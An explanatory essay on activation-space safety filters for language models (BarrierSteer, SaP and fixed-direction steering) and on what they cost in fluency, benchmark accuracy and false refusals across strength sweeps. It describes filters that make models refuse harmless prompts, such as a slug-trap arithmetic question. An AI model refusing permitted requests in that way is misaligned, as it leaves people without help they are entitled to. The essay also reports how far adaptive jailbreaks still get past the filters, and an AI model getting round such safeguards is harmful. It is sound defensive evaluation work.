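# What activation-space safety filters cost in fluency, usefulness and false refusals

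## What the filter does and what counts as a cost

An activation-space safety filter works inside a language model while the model generates text. At each step, it applies a learned test to the model's activations, which are the intermediate numbers in its computation, and changes them if the test classes them as unsafe. It does not change the model's parameters. Researchers build such filters mainly to counter jailbreaks, which are prompts written or optimised to get round a model's safety training.

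*Barrier Steering* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) proposes a filter because other defences have limits. Safety training leaves gaps that jailbreaks exploit. A second model that checks the text adds computing time. A small classifier on the model's internal numbers needs little computation, but an operator can use it only to block an answer, not to improve it. A filter tries to improve the answer by changing those numbers, which the model also needs for grammar, arithmetic and everything else. The damage depends on how far and how often the filter moves them, and on whether the request was harmless.

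### One token, with the filter on

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It converts each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer brings in information from earlier positions in the text (an operation called attention), does further calculation at each position, and adds the result to the vector already there. This running sum is commonly called the residual stream, as in *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023). The vector at one layer for one token position is called a hidden state, or activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and starts again.

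A hidden state therefore carries information about much more than the word at its position. By the middle layers, it reflects the whole prompt and everything the model has written so far, so a test on that one vector may be able to tell a dangerous answer from a harmless one.

Suppose a gardener asks Llama 2 7B: "A slug trap takes 3 grams of yeast per 200 ml of water. How much yeast do I need to kill the slugs in five beds, at 400 ml a bed?" The right answer is 30 grams, and the model has so far written "You will need". Llama 2 7B is a Meta model with 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers. The filter sits at layer 20, the layer used by Tran and colleagues and in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025).

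The model runs the text through the first 20 layers. The filter then applies the learned test to the hidden state at the latest position. If the state passes, the remaining 12 layers run as usual. If it fails, the filter computes a vector to replace it, and the remaining layers run on the replacement. They produce the probabilities, the model picks a token, perhaps "30", and the loop begins again on "You will need 30", with a new hidden state to test.

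An answer of 300 tokens means roughly 300 tests, so a long, harmless answer has many chances to trigger the filter even if the error rate per token is low. A shift at one token also affects later tokens, because attention carries the altered state forward. The filter influences word choice only indirectly, by changing the input to later layers. *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes that the effect of steering with a fixed vector therefore depends on the hidden state it is applied to and on the computation that follows. A shift that leaves one sentence intact can ruin another.

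### Three families of correction

SaP (Safety Polytope) is the projection method that Chen and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025. It maps the hidden state to 16,384 features through a single layer with a simple nonlinearity, then checks those features against a set of linear inequalities. Each inequality defines one side, or facet, of a polytope, which is a region with flat sides. If a state satisfies every inequality, it is in the safe set and SaP leaves it alone. Otherwise, SaP searches for the nearest state that does, measuring distance as the sum of the absolute changes in the state's numbers. Chen and colleagues approximate that nearest state with 100 small gradient steps on a combined penalty, in which a weight, lambda, sets how heavily violations count relative to the distance moved.

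BarrierSteer, the method of Tran and colleagues, takes its correction from control theory, where engineers use barrier functions to keep a robot or vehicle out of dangerous states. Small neural networks compute a score b(h) for the hidden state h, and the state counts as safe if b(h) ≥ 0. Because the networks are nonlinear, the boundary of the safe set can curve. The default version computes four such scores and merges them into one that is zero or more only if all four are. When the merged score is negative, BarrierSteer takes the change in hidden state from the previous token to the current one and finds the smallest adjustment to it that makes the score rise fast enough. The required rate is the score's distance below zero multiplied by alpha, the correction strength. A single formula gives the adjustment, which is made at most once per token. It pushes the state towards the safe set,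 whereas SaP searches for a point inside the set. The direction of the push follows the local slope of the score, so it differs from token to token.

Fixed-direction steering is an older, simpler method that serves as the comparison. Turner and colleagues run the model on two contrasting prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", subtract one set of hidden states from the other, multiply the difference by a chosen coefficient and add the result to the hidden states while the model processes a user's prompt. For safety work, Tran and colleagues subtract the average unsafe hidden state from the average safe one to get a direction $r$. They then either add it, $h' = h + \alpha r$, or remove the state's component along it, $h' = h - r(r^\top r)^{-1}r^\top h$. Removal, called directional ablation, is a projection in the geometrical sense but involves no learned region. Neither operation has a trigger,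 so the gardener's question gets the same treatment as a request for a bomb recipe. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites several earlier works that found such steering fragile and sensitive to its strength, and found that one coefficient often works poorly across varied inputs. Conditional steering keeps the fixed direction and adds a test that decides when to apply it.

### Garbled text, wrong answers, false refusals

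The gardener's question is harmless, so any change for the worse in the answer is pure cost. It could take several forms.

Suppose a user asks how much yeast to mix with water to kill slugs. The model might write "You will need 30 grams yeast the yeast of water grams slug the", which gives the right number in a garbled sentence. It might write "You will need 24 grams of yeast, stirred into two litres of water", which is fluent but gives the wrong amount. Or it might write "I'm sorry, but I can't help with killing animals", which contains no error of grammar or calculation but doesn't help the user.

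There is a plausible reason why each of these can occur without the others. "30" and "24" fit the sentence equally well, so a shift that makes the wrong number more likely than the right one spoils the answer but leaves the grammar intact. Chat models already produce fluent refusals, so a shift during the first few tokens may be enough to start one, and the model can then complete it without the filter firing again. Garbling probably requires a replacement state unlike those the upper layers received in training, perhaps at many tokens in a row. Even then, a correct figure can survive if the model wrote it before the garbling began.

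An accuracy score alone can't distinguish a model that has become worse at answering from one that has stopped answering, because a refusal to do a sum counts as a wrong answer on a mathematics test. Chen and colleagues tried a variant of SaP that outputs "Sorry" whenever a token fails the filter's check, instead of steering the model. They interpreted its lower accuracy on multiple-choice questions as a sign that it may reject reasonable requests.

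Unfiltered models also ramble, miscalculate and refuse harmless questions, so a filter's cost is the difference between the same model's results with and without it on the same prompts.

### The measures

For fluency the usual figure is perplexity. Given a text of N tokens, a language model assigns each token $x_i$ a probability in light of the tokens before it, and

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})\right).$$

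If a model assigns every token a probability of one in ten, the perplexity is 10. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. The result depends on which model does the scoring and what text it scores. Turner and colleagues had the steered model score sentences from the web, to see whether it could still predict human writing. In another experiment, they had a separate model, a version of GPT-3, score what the steered model wrote. Only this second experiment tests directly for garbled output. Neither use of perplexity measures truth or helpfulness. A fluent wrong answer and a polite refusal both score well, and a phrase that repeats endlessly can score better than decent prose.

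Two benchmarks stand in for ordinary usefulness. MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) consists of multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, with four options each, so guessing earns about 25%. Evaluators commonly take the answer from the probabilities the model gives to the option letters. When they do, the model writes almost nothing, so MMLU can miss damage that builds up over a paragraph. GSM8K is a set of school-level arithmetic word problems. The model writes out its working and the grader checks the final number, so an error at any step can make the answer wrong. The grader does not check whether the working is readable. Few of the problems sound dangerous, so GSM8K is a poor test of how the filter treats harmless requests close to its boundary.

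*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) covers those requests with 250 handwritten safe prompts, 25 in each of ten types, that all use the vocabulary of unsafe ones. The types include homonyms, figures of speech, violent verbs with innocent targets ("What's the best way to gut a fish?"), violence inside video games, definitions, historical events, and questions about discrimination and privacy that have a harmless reading. The slug question belongs with the innocent targets. Another 200 prompts are unsafe contrasts, most of them made with minimal edits, such as changing killing a Python process to killing a person. Without these contrasts, a model that complied with every request would get a perfect score. A benign neighbour is a safe prompt with an unsafe counterpart of this kind.

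Röttger and colleagues sort each response into full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Partial refusals include responses that object to the question and then answer it. Whether a later evaluation counts these as refusals can change its refusal rate considerably. Each of the 250 prompts is worth 0.4 percentage points. Two limits of the test matter particularly for filters. Every prompt is a single English sentence, so the test doesn't cover long documents or extended conversations. Any direct attempt at an answer also counts as full compliance, however inaccurate or irrelevant, so the gardener's answer of 24 grams would count too.

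Attack success is the share of adversarial prompts that obtain a harmful answer. It measures how well the filter does its job, and it should be reported alongside the costs because a filter that never fires has none. Chen and colleagues and Tran and colleagues take their main attacks from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and attack methods. Some methods search automatically for strings that break a model's refusals, some use jailbreaks that people wrote, and one sends the harmful request unchanged. In the tests of Tran and colleagues, a classifier model judges whether the response is harmful. These attacks are static, meaning that the attacker chose them before the filter was applied, so the attack success figure leaves out attackers who respond to the defence. An adaptive attack, which optimises its prompt against the model with the filter running, is a harder test, but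 its result applies only to the search method used, and a better method might find attacks that it missed.

Both versions count nonsense as a successful defence, just like a sensible refusal, because it is not a harmful answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that SaP can produce incoherent text under many attacks, chiefly on one of their three models. A filter that ruins the model's language will tend to score very well on attack success, and the damage can show up only in the other measures.

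Barrier methods come with a mathematical guarantee that, under stated assumptions, the correction keeps the hidden state in the learned safe set or moves it closer. The guarantee does not cover perplexity, accuracy or refusals. A filter that replaced every hidden state, harmless or not, with one fixed vector from deep inside the safe set would satisfy the constraint at every token, but it would erase whatever the first 20 layers had computed at that position. SaP and BarrierSteer avoid this because both look for a small change to the hidden state, but even a small change there can make a large difference in the text.

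## How far a correction moves the model

### The length of one correction

The length of a BarrierSteer correction follows from the rule that the filter adjusts the latest step, v = h_t − h_(t−1), as little as possible. Let g be the slope of the score b, a vector that points in the direction in which the score rises fastest and whose length |g| gives the rate. Tran and colleagues then find the replacement step u by solving

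$$\min_u \|u - v\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g \cdot u + \alpha b \ge 0.$$

Because b is negative, the constraint requires the step to raise the score by at least α|b|, assuming a constant slope along the way. Sometimes v already does that, and the state stays where it is. Otherwise v falls short by −αb − g·v. The cheapest remedy is to move straight along g, since sideways movement adds distance without raising the score. Each unit of movement along g raises the score by |g|, so the filter moves the state by

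$$\text{length} = \frac{\max(0,\; -\alpha b - g \cdot v)}{|g|}.$$

A projection onto the boundary would have to close the whole deficit |b|, which takes a movement of about |b|/|g|. This estimate assumes that the slope |g| is constant, but the boundary is curved and the slope of a five-layer network can change on the way to it.

Suppose that at some token of the slug-trap answer, b = −2, |g| = 0.5 and g·v = −0.3, so the latest step lowered the score. These numbers are invented to show how the terms compare.

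| Correction | Distance moved | Score afterwards (first order) |
|---|---|---|
| BarrierSteer, α = 0.001 | 0.604 | −1.698 |
| BarrierSteer, α = 0.01 | 0.64 | −1.68 |
| BarrierSteer, α = 0.1 | 1.0 | −1.5 |
| BarrierSteer, α = 1 | 4.6 | +0.3 |
| Full projection | 4.0 | 0 |

The BarrierSteer correction lengths all equal 0.6 + 4α. The 4 is the projection distance, and α sets what fraction of it the filter adds. The 0.6 is the part of the latest step that moved away from the safe set, which the filter cancels in full whatever the value of α. At α = 1 the correction is 4.6, longer than the projection distance, so it carries the state past the boundary.

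As α approaches zero, the correction in this example shrinks to a limit of 0.6. Cutting α from 0.01 to 0.001 shortens it by about 6%. Even the smallest setting still applies a correction, so an operator who wants no intervention has to disable the trigger.

If v had raised the score by 0.3 instead of lowering it, the length would be 4α − 0.6, or zero for any α up to 0.15. At low strength, then, the filter blocks steps that lower the score and leaves alone those that raise it. At the first token of an answer, the published algorithm uses the state at the end of the prompt as both the "previous" and the current state, so v is zero and the length is 4α. It ranges from 0.004 at α = 0.001 to 4.0 at α = 1. Since a refusal usually starts with the first few words, this large first correction could be one reason why strong settings produce so many refusals, though Tran and colleagues don't test the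 idea.

Tran and colleagues acknowledge that a single correction may not land inside the safe set, and in the example it does so only at α = 1. They also assume that v is a good local description of how the hidden state is moving. That assumption is reasonable for a robot whose controller reads its position many times a second, but successive hidden states belong to different words and may be far apart. If v is large, the part of the correction that α doesn't control can be large too. They don't report how large the corrections were in practice, so any harm from stronger corrections has to be inferred from benchmark scores.

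### The strength sweep on Qwen2-1.5B

Tran and colleagues ran BarrierSteer at seven strengths on Qwen2-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba. Figures are percentages, with the standard deviation between runs. The first row shows results without the filter.

| α | Static attack success | Adaptive attack success | XSTest refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no filter | 23.89 | 62.00 | 27.60 | 55.69 | 24.94 |
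| 0.001 | 0.20 ± 0.26 | 56.80 ± 9.34 | 28.00 ± 1.70 | 55.72 ± 0.04 | 13.03 ± 0.14 |
| 0.01 | 0.66 ± 0.47 | 24.80 ± 1.79 | 29.44 ± 1.49 | 55.65 ± 0.05 | 12.95 ± 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.06 ± 0.10 | 12.67 ± 13.61 | 60.13 ± 21.70 | 50.24 ± 4.58 | 12.36 ± 1.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.02 ± 0.03 | 4.67 ± 5.03 | 66.53 ± 14.34 | 45.94 ± 7.02 | 11.37 ± 1.93 |
| 0.3 | 0.04 ± 0.07 | 1.33 ± 2.31 | 69.73 ± 8.95 | 43.59 ± 6.07 | 10.69 ± 0.72 |
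| 0.5 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 9.33 ± 11.02 | 74.13 ± 2.81 | 40.45 ± 4.03 | 9.30 ± 1.25 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 ± 0.00 | 2.67 ± 1.15 | 76.93 ± 4.64 | 37.80 ± 2.81 | 7.25 ± 0.16 |

The weakest setting, α = 0.001, cuts the success rate of static attacks (those fixed in advance) from 23.9% to 0.2%, so there is no reason to use a stronger setting against them. At α = 0.001 the filter adds only a thousandth of the projection distance, so cancelling the downhill part of each step seems to be enough to defeat nearly all static attacks on this model.

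GSM8K accuracy also drops from 24.9% to 13.0% at the weakest setting, then barely changes until α passes 0.1, as one would expect if even the weakest setting shifts the state a good deal. But something in the experimental set-up probably contributed to the drop, because three very different methods that shared it had nearly the same accuracy. SaP, adding a fixed direction and removing one all scored between 12.4% and 13.1% on the same test and model.

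Adaptive attacks are the reason to use a stronger correction. Raising α from 0.001 to 0.01 cut their success rate from 56.8% to 24.8% and barely worsened the other measures. That is a larger effect than a 6% change in length would suggest, so α probably mattered more in the real runs than in the worked example, perhaps because v was zero or already pointed uphill at some tokens.

The next tenfold increase in α lowered adaptive success by another 12 points, to 12.7%, but raised refusals on XSTest from 29.4% to 60.1%, or about 77 more refusals among 250 harmless questions. MMLU accuracy fell from 55.7% to 50.2%. Raising α to 0.3 reduced adaptive success to 1.3%, while refusals rose by a further 10 points and MMLU fell by nearly 7. Above 0.3 there was no visible gain in protection. At α = 1, adaptive success was 2.7%, refusals were 76.9% and MMLU was 37.8%. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the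 model had by then lost more than half of its margin over chance.

The refusal rate at α = 0.1 varies widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points. Tran and colleagues describe the table as covering five runs, but an average of 60.13% on 250 prompts is possible with three runs, not five. If there were three, the highest and lowest refusal rates were about 40 points apart. The models decoded greedily (they always chose the most probable token), so most of this variation presumably comes from training the barrier networks. Two barriers trained on the same data could then behave very differently at the same α, so an operator who retrains the barrier can't assume that a previously mild setting is still mild.

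The success rate of adaptive attacks also doesn't fall steadily as α increases. It is 1.3% at α = 0.3, rises to 9.3% at 0.5 and then falls again. Tran and colleagues attribute this to randomness in the attack search and in the responses, which is plausible given the spread of 11 points at 0.5. The data are therefore too noisy to rank the settings from 0.2 upwards or to establish 0.3 as the best.

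A second sweep on the same model used the Top-2 version of BarrierSteer, which corrects for the two most violated scores instead of merging all four. As α rose from 0.01 to 1, MMLU accuracy fell only from 55.7% to 54.3%, whereas the default version lost nearly 18 points. Refusals rose from 30.3% to 74.3%, as much as in the default version, and GSM8K accuracy fell from 12.4% to 8.0%. So the MMLU loss depends on how the filter combines its scores, not on strength alone, while refusals rose sharply with strength in both versions. Tran and colleagues don't explain the difference in MMLU loss, which is puzzling because the default version's merged score closely tracks the single most violated one.

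### The same setting on three other models

Tran and colleagues repeated the sweep on Ministral-8B, Llama 2 7B and Gemma-2-9B. These are the averages at four of the seven strengths.

| Model | α | Static | Adaptive | XSTest refusals | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | no filter | 51.2 | 74.0 | 20.4 | 64.7 | 64.2 |
| | 0.01 | 8.6 | 61.3 | 15.5 | 64.5 | 53.0 |
| | 0.1 | 0.8 | 19.6 | 21.0 | 63.1 | 62.6 |
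| | 0.2 | 0.3 | 11.3 | 68.3 | 55.8 | 10.3 |
| | 1.0 | 0.0 | 7.3 | 57.9 | 43.9 | 5.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | no filter | 6.1 | 72.0 | 41.6 | 46.5 | 20.9 |
| | 0.01 | 1.3 | 18.7 | 43.6 | 46.5 | 21.4 |
| | 0.1 | 1.3 | 1.6 | 43.4 | 46.6 | 20.9 |
| | 0.2 | 0.9 | 2.0 | 44.8 | 46.1 | 18.0 |
| | 1.0 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 49.1 | 44.4 | 16.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | no filter | 19.5 | 70.0 | 28.0 | 71.9 | 74.2 |
| | 0.01 | 0.0 | 73.0 | 35.0 | 71.8 | 73.8 |
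| | 0.1 | 0.0 | 53.0 | 32.0 | 71.9 | 73.7 |
| | 0.2 | 0.0 | 64.0 | 33.8 | 71.3 | 73.5 |
| | 1.0 | 0.0 | 67.0 | 34.2 | 65.3 | 67.2 |

The other models show only part of the Qwen pattern. MMLU and GSM8K scores are lower at α = 1 than without the filter on every model, but the point at which scores start to fall and the benefit the operator gets in return vary widely.

Up to α = 0.1, the filter degrades Ministral little on average, apart from an odd dip in GSM8K at 0.01 that comes with a spread of 14 points. Raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 cuts GSM8K accuracy from 62.6% to 10.3% and more than triples refusals, while adaptive attack success falls by only 8 points. Someone who had tested the filter at 0.1 and then raised α slightly for safety would have had no warning of this drop in accuracy or rise in refusals.

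The filter works best on Llama 2. At α = 0.1, it cuts the success rate of adaptive attacks from 72% to 1.6%, with almost no change in fluency, usefulness or false refusals. Raising α further worsens these three measures without lowering the success rate. Llama 2 already refused 41.6% of the harmless XSTest questions without the filter, which left fewer that the filter could make it refuse.

On Gemma, increasing the correction strength α does very little to improve the defence. Static attacks never succeed from α = 0.01 upwards, but adaptive attacks succeed more than half the time at every setting. Their lowest average success rate, 53% at α = 0.1, has a spread of 23 points. Refusals rise by 5 points at α = 0.001 and then stay roughly level up to α = 1, which is again consistent with the filter still acting at its weakest setting. MMLU scores start to fall noticeably at α = 0.5.

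The formula for the length helps explain why the same value of α has different effects on different models. α sets the length as a fraction of the projection distance |b|/|g|, which depends on the trained barrier and on how large the model's hidden states are. Multiplying the whole score by ten would not change this distance, because b and g would grow by the same factor. The amount of displacement that the later layers tolerate probably varies between models too. Tran and colleagues therefore suggest choosing α for each deployment. They say that their main comparison uses 0.01, but its figures for these three models match the rows for 0.1.

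A second setting, κ, also affects the length of the correction. The default version merges its four scores with a smooth approximation to the minimum, and κ controls how sharp that approximation is. The merged score can lie below the lowest of the four by as much as ln(4)/κ, which is 1.39 at κ = 1 and 0.014 at κ = 100. A lower merged score means a larger deficit and a longer correction. On Gemma at α = 0.2, lowering κ from 100 to 1 reduced MMLU from 71.0% to 44.3%. Static attack success was zero at both values, so the longer correction brought no benefit on those attacks. The row for κ = 100 uses the same settings as the row for α = 0.2 in the table above, but its GSM8K score is 67.4% instead of 73.5%, and its XSTest refusal rate is 38.5% instead of 33.8%. Differences of a few points between settings therefore deserve little weight.

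### Lambda in SaP

SaP has a strength setting, λ, because Chen and colleagues replace the safety constraint with a penalty. An exact search for the nearest safe state would have no such setting, because the starting state and the constraint determine the answer. With a single flat facet, where moving the state by one unit reduces the violation by an amount a, each unit of movement adds 1 to the distance and removes λa from the penalty. The best point is therefore where the violation reaches zero if λa is greater than 1, and the starting state if λa is less than 1. Above that threshold, increasing λ doesn't change the best point. It can still affect the result in practice, because the search stops after 100 steps and a heavier penalty makes each step longer.

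Tran and colleagues varied λ on Gemma-2-9B with the facets held fixed. Static attack success was 8.2% at λ = 1, 8.0% at 2, 8.1% at 5, 8.4% at 10 and 8.5% at 20, with spreads of 0.5 to 1.3 points. They attribute SaP's remaining failures mainly to its linear facets and the limits of the search, and they think a stronger correction would not fix them. The threshold argument also predicts this flat result. Their version divides the distance by the number of entries in the hidden state, which runs to thousands, so even λ = 1 may be far above the threshold.

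The table for this sweep reports only attack success, which stays flat as λ changes. Damage to ordinary answers could also stay flat, or it could rise steeply. Without MMLU, GSM8K or XSTest figures, the table can't show whether λ = 20 does more damage than λ = 1.

Chen and colleagues set lambda separately for each model, at 4 for Llama 2 7B, 0.25 for Ministral-8B and 10 for Qwen2-1.5B. Ministral had the lowest lambda, yet it is the model they single out for incoherent text under attack, so lambda alone is a poor guide to damage. Their penalty also includes a second weight, for inequalities that the state already satisfies. As the formula is written, this term lowers the penalty as the search moves deeper into the safe set. The weight is zero for Ministral, 0.0001 for Llama 2 and 5,000 for Qwen2. At 5,000, the distance term probably can't keep the search near the boundary, so SaP on Qwen2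 is only loosely a projection.

### Too much of a fixed direction

Work on fixed-direction steering offers an explanation of why text degrades when the displacement grows. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which one matrix converts the hidden state directly into token probabilities. In that model, adding α times a fixed vector changes the probability of a token z from p₀(z) to

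$$p_\alpha(z) \propto p_0(z)\, e^{\alpha M(z)},$$

where M(z) measures how strongly the vector favours that token. A token gains probability for as long as its M is above the current average. But the average itself rises as probability moves to the favoured tokens, and one token after another falls below it. Most tokens therefore rise to a peak and then decline, and those unrelated to the target concept peak first. At very high strength only the tokens with the largest M are left, whatever the question was.

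A correction is useful within a range of strengths where the model favours the intended words but still has enough others to write a sentence. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that the best strength varies with the context, so no single strength suits every prompt. They tested their predictions on eleven language models. The result applies to filters only by analogy, because BarrierSteer changes the direction of its correction from token to token, and about a dozen more layers of computation follow.

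Refusal follows a similar curve. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that steering two Qwen3 models towards refusal raised refusals of unsafe requests until the strength reached about 0.3 to 0.5. Beyond that, refusals fell to almost zero, which the paper attributes to disturbing the model's internal state too much. On the larger model, refusals of safe XSTest prompts peaked at about 52%. The drop in Ministral's XSTest refusals from 68.3% at α = 0.2 to 57.9% at α = 1 could have the same cause, but it could also be chance, since the second figure has a spread of 33 points.

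These strengths are not on a common scale. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, scaled their refusal directions to length 1 but still needed a strength of 100 on Gemma-2-9B, compared with 2.5 on Llama 3 8B. They compared 11 such directions, derived from different kinds of refusal and often far from parallel. With all 11, refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rose together along much the same path as strength increased, and both approached saturation, so choosing a better refusal direction would not have prevented the refusals of harmless prompts.

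Corrections still have an upper limit on strength when two are combined. *ALTSTEER* (2026) steers first towards refusal and then towards a constructive alternative, with a separate strength for each. Setting the second strength too high weakened the refusals or made the suggested alternatives worse.

*AlphaSteer* (2025) tries to keep side effects from growing with strength by making the length of the correction depend on the prompt. It multiplies the hidden state by a learned matrix to get the steering vector, and trains the matrix so that the vector is close to zero for benign prompts. Raising the strength from 0 to 0.4 shifted the hidden states of malicious prompts in a common direction and left those of benign prompts largely unchanged. The comparison methods preserved the model's usefulness only at low strengths.

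## Where the boundary sits and how often harmless text crosses it

Correction strength affects an answer only when the filter fires. How often it fires on harmless text depends on where the boundary lies. To set the boundary, Tran et al. and Chen et al. run a model on harmful requests, save its hidden states while it answers, label those states safe or unsafe, and fit a classifier that separates the two groups.

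### Training the test

BarrierSteer trains its scores with hinge losses. A hinge loss is a penalty that stays at zero while a condition holds and grows in proportion to the shortfall when it fails. For a state labelled safe, the condition is that every score is at least zero. For a state labelled unsafe, at least one score must be −ε or lower, where ε is a positive margin. Training minimises

$$\sum_{h\,\text{safe}}\sum_k \max(0,\,-b_k(h)) \;+\; \lambda_u \sum_{h\,\text{unsafe}} \max\big(0,\; \min_k b_k(h) + \varepsilon\big),$$

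where λ_u sets how heavily errors on unsafe states count. It is unrelated to the λ in SaP.

The loss penalizes unsafe states that are too close to the boundary, even on the correct side, but doesn't require safe states to keep any distance from it. With ε = 1, an unsafe state that scores exactly 0 incurs a penalty of 1, and one at −0.5 still incurs 0.5 although it is already on the correct side. A safe state that scores 0 incurs no penalty.

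Safe and unsafe training states overlap, so some errors are unavoidable. Suppose that a share p of the training states in a small region is unsafe, and that the network gives them all the same score b. Between 0 and −ε, lowering b by one unit adds 1 − p to the penalty for the safe states and removes λ_u p from the penalty for the unsafe ones. The best score is −ε if λ_u p is greater than 1 − p, and 0 if it is smaller. A region therefore falls outside the safe set when more than half of its states are unsafe at λ_u = 1, or more than a quarter at λ_u = 3. Raising λ_u catches more harmful text but also flags more harmless text.

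That condition does not depend on the margin ε. In this idealised case, ε affects only how far below zero the flagged states score, and so how far the filter later pushes them. In a real network, the score changes gradually from one state to the next, so a large ε can also move the boundary. The score has to fall from 0 to −ε by the time it reaches the unsafe states, and because safe states need no such margin, part of that fall may happen among them, which would put some safe states below zero.

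An operator can also move the boundary after training by setting a threshold δ, so that a state passes only if every score is at least δ. Raising δ shrinks the safe set, which reduces missed harms but increases false alarms. It also lengthens each correction by αδ/|g|, because the filter measures the deficit from δ instead of from zero. Tran and colleagues set δ to 0 for simplicity. Their sweeps of α change how strongly the filter corrects without moving the boundary.

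SaP uses a similar loss with flat facets, but requires the same margin on both sides. Safe states must lie inside every facet by that margin, and unsafe states must lie outside one facet by the same margin. Chen and colleagues set the margin to 60 for Llama 2 7B, 30 for Qwen2-1.5B and 5 for Ministral-8B.

Because the loss is a sum over tokens, p also depends on the mix of training data. Tran and colleagues gave each model the same harmful requests, but the models complied at very different rates.

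| Model | Safe tokens | Unsafe tokens | Unsafe share | Safe tokens per unsafe token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2,652,477 | 100,035 | 3.6% | 26.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2,340,020 | 412,082 | 15.0% | 5.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2,083,847 | 668,665 | 24.3% | 3.1 |
| Ministral-8B | 1,266,580 | 1,485,932 | 54.0% | 0.85 |

If training ran on this raw mix with λ_u = 1, the last column also shows how many times as frequent a kind of state must be among unsafe tokens as among safe ones, relative to the size of each group, before it falls outside the safe set. The threshold is 26.5 on Llama 2. On Ministral it is below 1, so a state slightly more typical of safe answers would still be flagged. This may partly explain why BarrierSteer did little damage on Llama 2 and a great deal on Ministral at high strength. It can't be the full explanation, because the method damaged Qwen2 more than Gemma even though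 Qwen2 has the higher ratio.

### Ordinary words inside a harmful answer

The labels come from a classifier that reads a complete response and returns one verdict. Tran and colleagues copy that verdict to every token of the response, and Chen and colleagues do the same in their HarmBench experiments.

Suppose a jailbroken model answers a request for an explosive with "You will need 30 grams of", followed by a chemical. The hidden states at "You", "will", "need" and "30" are all labelled unsafe in the training set, even though a harmless answer to a gardener about slug traps could start with the same words. If a response opens with a warning and then complies with a harmful request, the warning is also labelled unsafe.

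Tran and colleagues defend the method by arguing that hidden states depend on context, so the state at "need" after a bomb request differs from the state at "need" after a question about slugs. The states do differ, but a classifier learns to rely on the difference only if its training data include harmless answers that also begin "You will need". Without them, the classifier can do well by picking up anything that harmful answers share and the safe examples lack, such as the form of a recipe.

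In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues instead labelled only the state at the last word of each text in BeaverTails, a collection of questions and answers marked as safe or harmful. This avoids marking ordinary words as unsafe, but it trains the test on finished text, whereas a filter has to judge text in progress.

### What the safe examples are

In the HarmBench experiments, BarrierSteer's safe examples are responses that the classifier judged harmless, although the requests were harmful. The training set consists entirely of responses to the nine attack methods, so it contains no ordinary helpful answers, such as recipes or gardening advice. SaP's training set for HarmBench is narrower still, because for each model Chen and colleagues trained on 80% of the attack strings from only the three methods that succeeded most often.

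A response to a harmful request can be harmless because the model refuses, misinterprets the question, gives an answer too vague to help anyone, or writes nonsense after an attack string has disrupted its output. Tran and colleagues don't say how many of their safe examples are refusals. Refusals probably make up a large share of Llama 2's responses, since it rarely complied and also refuses many harmless questions. Their share of the tokens could be smaller, because a long evasive answer contributes many more hidden states than a short refusal.

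If refusals do dominate, the boundary may partly separate refusing from complying, rather than harmless from harmful. A direct, confident answer to the slug question would then resemble the unsafe examples because it complies, and pushing it towards the safe set would push it towards refusal. This is an inference, but it fits the rise in refusals with α on Qwen2 and Ministral. One result counts against it. When Tran and colleagues added the average difference between safe and unsafe states to every hidden state, refusals of harmless prompts changed by less than 5 points on all four models. However, that intervention also hardly reduced attacks on three of them, so it may have been too weak to show the effect.

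The safe examples can also include nonsense, because a classifier that checks only for harm labels garbled responses as safe. Each token in those responses then helps define the safe set. A hidden state can therefore be well inside the boundary while the model is writing gibberish, and the filter will not move it.

Tran and colleagues trained their classifier on 320 harmful behaviours and evaluated it on 80 others, a fair test of whether it recognises unfamiliar harms. Chen and colleagues report that their polytope correctly classified 91.2% of held-out examples on Llama 2, 90.8% on Ministral and 84.0% on Qwen2. These figures don't measure how often the filter would flag an ordinary user's question, because the test examples also came from attacks.

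### From one token to a whole answer

If each token of a harmless answer has probability q of triggering the filter, and tokens are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm in N tokens is

$$1-(1-q)^N.$$

For q = 0.1% and N = 300, this comes to about 26%.

| False alarms per token | 50 tokens | 300 tokens | 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| 0.1% | 4.9% | 25.9% | 63.2% |
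| 1% | 39.5% | 95.1% | over 99.9% |

To keep false alarms below 1% of 300-token answers, the filter could wrongly flag no more than about one harmless token in 30,000.

However, tokens are not independent, because neighbouring hidden states share the prompt and nearly all the preceding text. If one state lies close to the boundary, the next probably does too. The training labels strengthen this connection by rewarding the classifier for classifying every token of an answer the same way. When the filter corrects a state, it also changes the words that follow and the hidden states it tests later.

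False alarms will therefore tend to come in clusters, and the share of answers affected depends on how large those clusters are. At a rate of 0.1% per token, a 300-token answer contains 0.3 false alarms on average. If no answer had more than one, 30% of answers would be affected. If false alarms always came in runs of ten, about 3% would be affected, each with ten consecutive corrections. If the filter flagged either all or none of an answer, 0.1% would be affected, and those would be corrected from beginning to end.

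The filter will affect some topics more than others. A question about killing slugs may stay close to the boundary throughout the answer, while one about the capital of France may never come near it. Average results over all traffic can therefore look excellent even when people who ask about pest control, medicine or crime fiction get much worse service.

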